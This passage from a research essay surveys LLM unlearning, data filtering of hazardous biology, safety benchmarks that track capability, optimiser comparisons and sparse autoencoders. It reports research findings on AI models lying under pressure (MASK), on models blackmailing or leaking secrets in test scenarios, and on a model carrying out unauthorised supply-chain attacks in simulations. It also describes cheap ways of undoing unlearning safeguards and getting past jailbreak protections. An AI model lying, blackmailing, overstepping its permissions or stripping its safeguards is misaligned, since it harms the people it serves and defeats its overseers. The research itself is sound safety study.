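Low transfer counts against a method only if the stress test is fair. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that some tests give the model so much new information that it relearns the removed facts. They conclude that current evaluations may both overstate and understate success.

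A model retrained without the data shows how much the test itself teaches, because it has nothing to recover. After further training, it revealed only 2.13% on TOFU, so the test taught it very little. On the Enron emails it revealed 13.14%, perhaps because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. That is too much to ignore, but far below the 54% revealed after gradient ascent.

Training on an unrelated subject is a clearer test of whether a model still has the knowledge. Fan and colleagues trained the larger model, after unlearning, on maths problems or on one of two general language tasks. With NPO, its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 36% to between 53% and 70%. The maths problems contained no biology, so they can't have taught the model the answers. With RMU, accuracy only went from 32% to between 32% and 36%, but training on text from the forget set raised it to 79%.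 There was no retrained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that last rise was new learning.

Feng and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should take account of the task the model will be used for. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers only ask questions, a test that involves further training may be stricter than the company needs, and even a filter on names might be enough. But some companies let customers train their models further, and anyone can do so with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters are public. The paired questions are a fair test in all these settings because an ordinary user could easily ask about two people at once.

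### Hidden knowledge or an impossible goal

These methods may fail because they hide knowledge without removing it. NPO's results after training on maths support this explanation. So do measurements by Chen and colleagues, who compared each layer before and after unlearning. In the 28-layer model they tested, NPO left the internal activity almost unchanged until layer 24. A method that mostly changes the last few layers can block an answer while leaving intact the earlier steps that produce it.

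Another explanation is that nobody has defined the goal well enough for any method to meet it. Thaker and colleagues give evidence for this too. RMU lowers a model's accuracy on college-level virology from 52% to 26%, close to guessing, although the benchmark treats virology as knowledge to keep. Someone worried about biological weapons might welcome this loss, while a medical student would call it damage. Thaker and colleagues found a similar conflict in RWKU, a benchmark for removing facts about celebrities. None of its baseline methods made a model forget the chosen person while preserving closely related facts.

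The retrained model helps separate the two explanations. If the goal were impossible, the retrained model should fail too, but on TOFU it passes both the paired questions and the further-training test. Hidden knowledge is therefore the better explanation for low transfer on that benchmark. The unclear goal matters more for topics, where people can disagree about which answers count as success. It also helps explain how weak methods could get high scores, because without a retrained model to match, researchers could aim only for good results on the test questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes evaluation as still relying on substitutes for a retrained model.

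### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

If removal after training mostly hides knowledge, researchers could instead try to prevent a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents.

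The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The protection also withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of further training on biology texts, over ten times as much as protection from the best methods applied after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protection from those methods but had no effect on the filtered models. We'd expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out and the other methods had only hidden it.

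Later comparisons find a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much further training a model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed only 1.5 times as much further training after document filtering as after RMU. They needed 13 times as much as after RMU when individual medical words and phrases had been removed.

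In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, applied a step of gradient ascent to some of the documents they had removed. A model of about one billion parameters trained this way took 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering with RMU added after training. Gradient ascent had failed when researchers applied it to finished models, so this is unusually direct evidence that it matters when a method is applied. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

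In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering worked moderately well, but restoring the lost performance took only about $80 of computing, even for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing, and point out that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

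Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Combining filtering with a method applied after training helped, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and supplied passages.

The evidence on keeping hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models fits misdirected effort. Many researchers were refining methods that did well on WMDP but failed after the model was given modest further training, while work on the training data produced larger gains. Cost is probably part of the reason, since almost anyone can modify a finished model but few groups can afford to train one with billions of parameters.

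The case is weaker for privacy. A person may ask a company to delete their data years after training, and the company could not have known in advance to filter it out. Some methods prepare for such requests by dividing the training data and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that only part of the training needs repeating. Qiu, Tan and colleagues note that these methods give verifiable guarantees but can't help with a model that has already been trained. For such models, removal after training is still the core difficulty, and the low transfer on TOFU shows that much of the problem is unsolved.

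## AI safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Many unlearning methods score well without removing the knowledge they target. In other parts of AI safety, models have improved on the benchmarks, but safety research may not be the reason. A larger model trained on more text usually knows more and reasons better, so it may do better on a test of truthfulness or ethics even if nobody tried to make it more truthful or ethical.

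In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often scores on AI safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5, are now far behind the best, so the figures describe the situation in 2024.

### How the study worked

The team collected 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which hadn't had that training, and analysed the two groups separately. They ran each model on 12 general tests, on subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They then rescaled each test's results to the same average and spread, so that no test dominated the others.

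They then reduced each model's twelve scores to one number. One can picture a model as a point with twelve coordinates, one for each test. Models that do well on one general test usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The *first principal component* is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. It works out as a weighted sum,

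C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's rescaled scores and the weights w are the same for every model. Tests that agree closely with the rest get more weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests among chat models, and 78.3% among base models.

Finally, they compared the capability score with each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the models' order on one score matches their order on the other. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have no consistent relation. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

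| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks written by an algorithm | −0.28 |
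| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with general capability. For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. They found similar correlations between safety scores and training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models, with 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.67 for sycophancy.

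Benchmarks for the same property can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. *Calibration* means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the first model gets a better (lower) Brier score, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because it is right more often.

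### What a correlation of 0.9 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. With a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the variation in the models' safety ranks is shared with their capability ranks. The other 19% covers everything else, including differences in safety training and chance. The share falls quickly as the correlation does. ETHICS, with a correlation of 0.82, shares 68% of its variation with capability. Ren and colleagues call the 0.62 correlation for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, high, but it means a share of only 39%, so most of the variation has some other source.

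Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement. If every model scored between 60% and 62% on a benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 1 even though capability had hardly changed the score. The commenter nostalgebraist raised a related point under the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). In reply, adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters too. If the spread is small, a method aimed at safety can still stand out against the effect of scale.

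### Two readings of a high correlation

Ren and colleagues conclude that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers should leave it to the people making models more capable and work on problems that will persist or get worse. This fits the comparison of two futures, with and without the extra work. A year spent on a property that the next generation of models will have anyway adds little, so for a researcher choosing a topic, the problem is effectively saturated even if today's scores are far from perfect. It would still be worth working on a property that people need before the next generation arrives.

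The conclusion also depends on the benchmark measuring the safety property. If it mostly measures knowledge, a rising score shows only that models have gained knowledge, and there may have been no progress on the original problem. Researchers who work to raise that score would be misdirecting their effort. adamk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because the correlation fits both readings, and they lead to opposite advice.

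TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers correctly where people often believe something false. The concern about deception is that a model will say things it has reason to think are false, and a model with excellent knowledge can still do that. The high correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general capability is good evidence that misconceptions fade as models improve, but very weak evidence about deception.

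The study's conclusion about *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't fully check, has a similar weakness. It is based on how well models working alone answer questions from QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers in this area use such questions in experiments. To judge an oversight method, they would compare how often a person or weaker model answers correctly with and without it. The study's correlations don't measure that difference. They do support a narrower complaint by Ren and colleagues, that a method which only raises a model's own score on these questions is ordinary capability research.

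A low correlation isn't proof of a good benchmark either, since a test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero.

### Who or what deserves the credit

A reader called shash42 objected that stronger models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation could come partly from safety research. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not persist in more capable models or in models trained with new safety techniques.

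Base models haven't been through the later stage in which developers do most of their safety training, but TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability was still 0.70 among them, compared with 0.81 among chat models. The figures were 0.64 and 0.79 for MT-Bench, and −0.66 and −0.67 for sycophancy. So safety training can't fully explain these correlations, though it may have strengthened some of them.

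Training choices can strongly affect how a safety benchmark correlates with capability. Among the study's 63 image classifiers, resistance to small, deliberate alterations, within the 8/255 limit, had a correlation of −0.42 with ordinary accuracy. The classifiers included copies of the same network that researchers had adversarially trained at many different strengths. This training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so the negative correlation probably reflects how strongly they trained each copy.

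Successful safety research can produce a high correlation. If a technique works and every leading developer adopts it, the strongest models will also be the safest on that measure. In his replies, adamk describes the ideal as training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Further research on the property might then add little, but dropping the technique would be a mistake. As shash42 pointed out, WMDP's negative correlation could likewise turn positive if developers removed hazardous knowledge from their strongest models.

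If a developer replaces a small model with a large one and changes its safety training at the same time, someone has to vary scale and safety training separately to tell how much each contributed to the benchmark score.

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 70 |
| Large model | 75 | 80 |

The public sees the score rise from 60 to 80 after a developer enlarges a model and changes its training. If the developer had enlarged the model first, scale would have added 15 points and the new training 5. If the new training had come first, each would have added 10. The new training helps the large model less than the small one, so the credit given to each change depends on the order, even when the scores for all four combinations of model size and training are known. Correlations across released models usually include only two of those combinations.

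The UK's AI Security Institute tested how model size affects persuasiveness. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training, and the larger ones changed people's political views more. Training aimed specifically at persuasion had a bigger effect than size. Persuasiveness is a risk rather than a safety score, but safety researchers could use the same design to study honesty or resistance to jailbreaks, if they had access to models before safety training.

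### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks, removing those that ranked models unreliably or barely separated them. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with general capability than with scores on other benchmarks for the same property. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

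One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. For example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning score than like other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. In the 2024 study, BBQ's correlation with general capability was −0.37 for questions like this one and 0.77 for those that supply enough information to answer.

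Desai and colleagues also found that scoring format was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the property they were supposed to measure. Many of the general tests behind the 2024 capability score are multiple-choice, so a multiple-choice safety test might agree with them partly because it shares their format. Format is unlikely to explain the whole result for TruthfulQA, because adamk and colleagues report a high correlation for its free-answer version too.

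For honesty, even the direction of the correlation with capability has varied. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares authors with the 2024 study, follows that study's advice to separate honesty from knowledge. It puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, then asks it neutrally what it believes. A statement that contradicts the model's stated belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model with no consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

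A later post, *smarter models lie less*, reports the opposite trend on the same benchmark, with Claude 4 Sonnet avoiding lies 95% of the time. Its possible explanations include more safety training and models recognising that they are being tested. However, in Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on MASK, and 30% scored below 50.

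Tests of AI agents give weaker and less consistent correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the correlation with scores on two knowledge tests was −0.44. It weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out the original figure. They also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it vanished when they included 18.

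Wang and colleagues then measured the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks within each of six developers that had at least four models in the larger group. The correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety, although a few models per company are not enough to show which choices do.

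Resistance to jailbreaks gives the clearest evidence that safety work, and not just general capability, can improve safety results. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability explained only 9.7% of the variation in resistance (a correlation of about 0.31). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies put into them. In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get biological misuse information from the first and more than seven hours from the second. Between those releases, several companies added monitoring and further safety training. But AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so the worst-case problem that Rando and colleagues describe remains.

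Bad behaviour also persists in more recent models. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on.

The case for treating a safety problem as saturated is therefore strongest for factual misconceptions and the recognition of ordinary moral judgements, where the tests measure knowledge that larger models acquire anyway. Sycophancy, honesty under pressure and resistance to attack need separate work, because greater capability hasn't reliably improved them. Researchers who used TruthfulQA to measure honesty were studying a real problem with the wrong test, so their high scores were no reason to stop working on honesty.

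## Optimisers for training language models: gains that shrink with scale, and why

Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models grow, whether or not anybody works on safety. Optimiser research seemed to have the opposite problem, with gains that looked large on small models fading on bigger ones. Two teams have since tested some of the same methods at similar model sizes and reached opposite conclusions about whether the gains last. This makes the subfield a good test of whether survival at scale is a useful signal.

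### What an optimiser does

During *pretraining*, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. After each batch of text, the *optimiser* uses the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, to decide how far to move them. The standard optimiser, AdamW, changes a parameter w by the rule

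w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large gradients and those with small ones. The *learning rate* η sets the size of those steps, and the *weight decay* λ pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Researchers have to tune η, λ and several other settings, meaning they choose the values before training begins.

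AdamW has been the default optimiser for nearly a decade, partly because it trains language models much better than simpler rules do. It is also convenient because it treats each parameter separately, so developers can split the work among any number of chips (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026).

Most of a model's parameters form matrices, but AdamW ignores that structure. *Matrix-based optimisers* such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use it. Any matrix M of proposed changes can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the step.

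A "2× speedup" usually means a new optimiser reaches the same loss as AdamW with half as much training text. If the new optimiser needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4×. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, so a real 2× speedup would save a lot of money. Developers have claimed a 2× speedup for at least six optimisers.

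Measured speedups are very sensitive to small errors in loss. Loss falls so slowly with extra compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. If poor tuning leaves AdamW's loss 2% too high, a new optimiser that is no better than well-tuned AdamW will appear about 1.4× faster.

### An earlier audit, in metric learning

A baseline audit can catch errors of this kind. A well-known example comes from *metric learning*, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can, for example, search for pictures like one they have. Papers in this area kept proposing new loss functions, and many reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

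Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several reasons for these gains. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network's top match on a dataset of bird photographs was correct 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for an older network its competitors used. Most papers also chose their settings using results on the test data. Many copied low scores for the old methods from earlier papers without rerunning those methods. Some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs.

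Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network and the same tuning procedure, and averaged ten runs of each. On the bird photographs, the top-ranked match was correct 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, more often than with any of the newer methods. The best newer method beat the contrastive loss by about four percentage points on cars and three on products.

The audit suggests that inventing new loss functions was close to an exhausted method, since changing the network made more difference. It doesn't show that the problem itself was saturated, because accuracy on birds was still far from 100%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the subfield lost more than four years of effort to the faulty comparisons, and lists eight similar cases in other areas, from face detection to question answering.

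### Tuning AdamW properly

The corresponding audit for optimisers, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in September 2025. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion are matrix-based. The other six, including Lion, MARS and Sophia, adjust each parameter separately, as AdamW does. Training text ranged from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the most of limited computing, to eight times that.

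The team tuned the optimisers in three stages. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then ran further combinations of model size and data, re-tuning only the settings whose best values had shifted. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search would have taken too much compute, they fitted a formula to the earlier results and used it to predict good settings.

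Much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines. Many papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

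No optimiser was more than 1.4× as fast as tuned AdamW. Those that adjust each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2× AdamW's speed. Matrix-based optimisers were faster, but their speedup shrank from as much as 1.4× at 130 million parameters to about 1.3× at the next two sizes and 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the lower loss no longer improved performance on other tasks. On ten standard tests, the models trained on the most text averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

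Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published a second large benchmark in the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for which they trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. They also found that tuning could reverse a ranking. In one comparison, SOAP beat AdamW with the settings from a popular codebase but lost once the team improved those settings.

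The two teams disagreed about which alternatives were best. In Semenov and colleagues' largest experiments, the leaders were MARS and AdEMAMix, a relative of AdamW that Wen and colleagues didn't test. Muon did well only in a version that applied weight decay to the whole model. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 0.02 or 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Small batches give noisier gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix are good at averaging out noise. But Semenov and colleagues trained their 720-million-parameter models with batches of a million tokens, so batch size can't explain the difference there. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to the lower learning rates, some of which Semenov and colleagues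 had carried over from smaller models.

### How wrong settings can make a good method fade

In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues challenged the finding that matrix-based optimisers lose their advantage as models grow, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They used models with the same widths and depths as those in the audit. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model, then adjusted its settings for larger ones using rules they had derived mathematically and tested. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly disappeared when the settings were left unchanged as the models grew.

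Each layer of a model computes weighted sums of its inputs, and the number of inputs is the layer's *width*. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, in each step. If those changes all push the output in the same direction, the output moves by about η times the width. The width triples between the smallest and largest models in the audit, so the same learning rate would move the output three times as far, and η should fall to a third. Muon instead fixes the strength of the whole matrix of changes, so the same learning rate works at any width in the model's inner layers. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make its steps three times too small.

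Weight decay can go wrong in the opposite direction. By the formula above, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, and Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should also fall to about a third when the width triples. AdamW's η already falls, so its λ can stay the same, but Muon's η stays constant, so leaving λ unchanged makes the decay about three times too strong. When the team scaled Muon's η and λ the way that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1×, similar to the audit's result.

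This may explain the audit's result. Wen and colleagues re-tuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but for Muon they re-tuned only the learning rate. They also ran a full search to check AdamW's predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters, but report no such search for Muon. But a single weight decay was nearly optimal for Muon in all their first-stage tests, which went up to about 500 million parameters, so any serious harm from keeping it fixed would have to come mostly from the last increase in size.

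Qiu and colleagues checked their own rules more evenly, by halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimisers on larger models. None of these changes improved the results. But they trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, so their check doesn't cover the audit's longest runs. Their batches were also small, at about 0.12 million tokens, and they expect matrix-based optimisers to do even better with larger batches.

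Three of the audit's four authors have since worked on the same problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) specify that the gains shrink under standard, constant weight decay. Their alternative, Hyperball, drops weight decay and fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. In a post about the method, they report a 20–30% speedup over standard weight decay, with settings that carry over to wider and deeper models.

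A gain may disappear on larger models because the idea is weak or because researchers chose the wrong settings for that size. To find out which, they need to vary the settings on the larger model. If a different learning rate restores the gain, the method was sound. If every nearby setting does worse, the method probably does lose its advantage with scale.

A steady gain can also mislead if the baseline is equally weak at every model size. Before the audit, another team reported that Muon was consistently twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues found a speedup of more than about 1.4×.

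### Evidence from very large models

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The strongest sign that Muon works at much larger sizes is that developers have used it to train expensive models. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), citing faster learning and more stable training, and kept AdamW for a few components. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refined version of Muon and notes that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had also found it better than the original.

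These decisions make the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters look doubtful, since developers had strong financial reasons to choose well. But a successful run with Muon doesn't show how well AdamW would have done. Finding out would take a second run, and few developers will pay to train a huge model twice. Developers who tried Muon and abandoned it may also not have published their results.

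Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA compared optimisers on two large models. One had 30 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them for each token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, used 8 billion for each token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, each training run took about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 35 times as many as the largest run in the 2025 audit.

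| Test scores (%) | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Harder version (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Maths, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon did as well or better on nine of these ten comparisons, though many of the differences are small, and it improved one model's maths but worsened the other's. Its clearest advantage was that it stayed stable as batches grew, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let developers use more chips at once and finish training sooner, which could matter more to them than needing less text.

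In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, Muon's run also had a larger batch and a schedule that gradually increased the batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. Khona and colleagues chose the learning rates by matching the average size of the optimisers' updates. This takes much less compute than tuning each optimiser, but Qiu and colleagues regard it as the wrong way to scale Muon to wider models. If they are right, the comparison may understate how well Muon can perform. Khona and colleagues also don't convert their results into a speedup, so it is unclear whether 1.1× or 1.4× is closer to the true speedup at this size.

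Fewer tokens don't always mean less time, because Muon does extra calculations at every step. Wen and colleagues cite work that keeps this overhead below 10% with good software, but other tests found much more. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when both optimisers had equal time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon made more progress per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner.

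Pretraining loss may also be an unreliable measure of the final model's quality, because developers nearly always *fine-tune* a pretrained model, or train it further for particular uses. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining text, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. If the trend continues to frontier scale, an optimiser could achieve a lower pretraining loss and still produce a worse model after fine-tuning.

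Only organisations with very large computing clusters can test this directly. Wen and colleagues worked with chips roughly equivalent to 12 NVIDIA H100s, and Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight H100s for most experiments. Software and model design can be obstacles too. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot's success with Muon depended partly on luck. The software it used happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, and later versions dropped that approach. Its models also consisted mostly of small matrices, so the extra calculations took little compute. A team with a different design could find Muon slow for reasons unrelated to how well it trains models.

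Outside researchers can therefore be fairly confident that matrix-based optimisers bring real gains and that many earlier variations on AdamW brought little. The problem isn't saturated, and some of the effort that went into beating a badly tuned AdamW would have been better spent on scaling rules. Only the largest developers can measure how much of the gain remains at frontier scale, in time and money as well as tokens.

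## Sparse autoencoders: a popular interpretability method fails simple comparisons

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how a neural network works from its internal parts. Optimiser researchers agree on a measure to lower, the loss, but interpretability researchers have no such measure because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. From 2023, many of them worked on a method called the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) and judged it by scores that were easy to compute. When researchers compared SAEs with much simpler methods in 2025, the SAEs usually performed worse.

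### Why the method attracted so much work

A network is built from *neurons*, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. Researchers have found that some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to more than one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Networks would be fairly easy to interpret if each neuron stood for only one concept.

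The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. With two neurons, activations of 0.5 and 0 might mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if few concepts are active at once. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* stresses the difference between this hypothesis and polysemanticity, which researchers have observed.

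An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train to separate the overlapping patterns. It approximates the list of activations x as

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern of activations, called a *feature*, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. The constant b is the same for every input. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

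The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2,304 activations from a small Google model using 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

The method needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. In May 2024, Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a public version of the model in which Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked it how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic suggested that developers could use the same technique on features for deception or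 dangerous code.

SAEs also let researchers publish one new design after another, each with a lower approximation error at a given number of active features. But nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features became useful, or whether the features matched the concepts the network uses.

### Comparisons with simple probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the input. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer training examples and make fewer obvious mistakes than one that uses the raw activations.

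Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and telling whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the activations.

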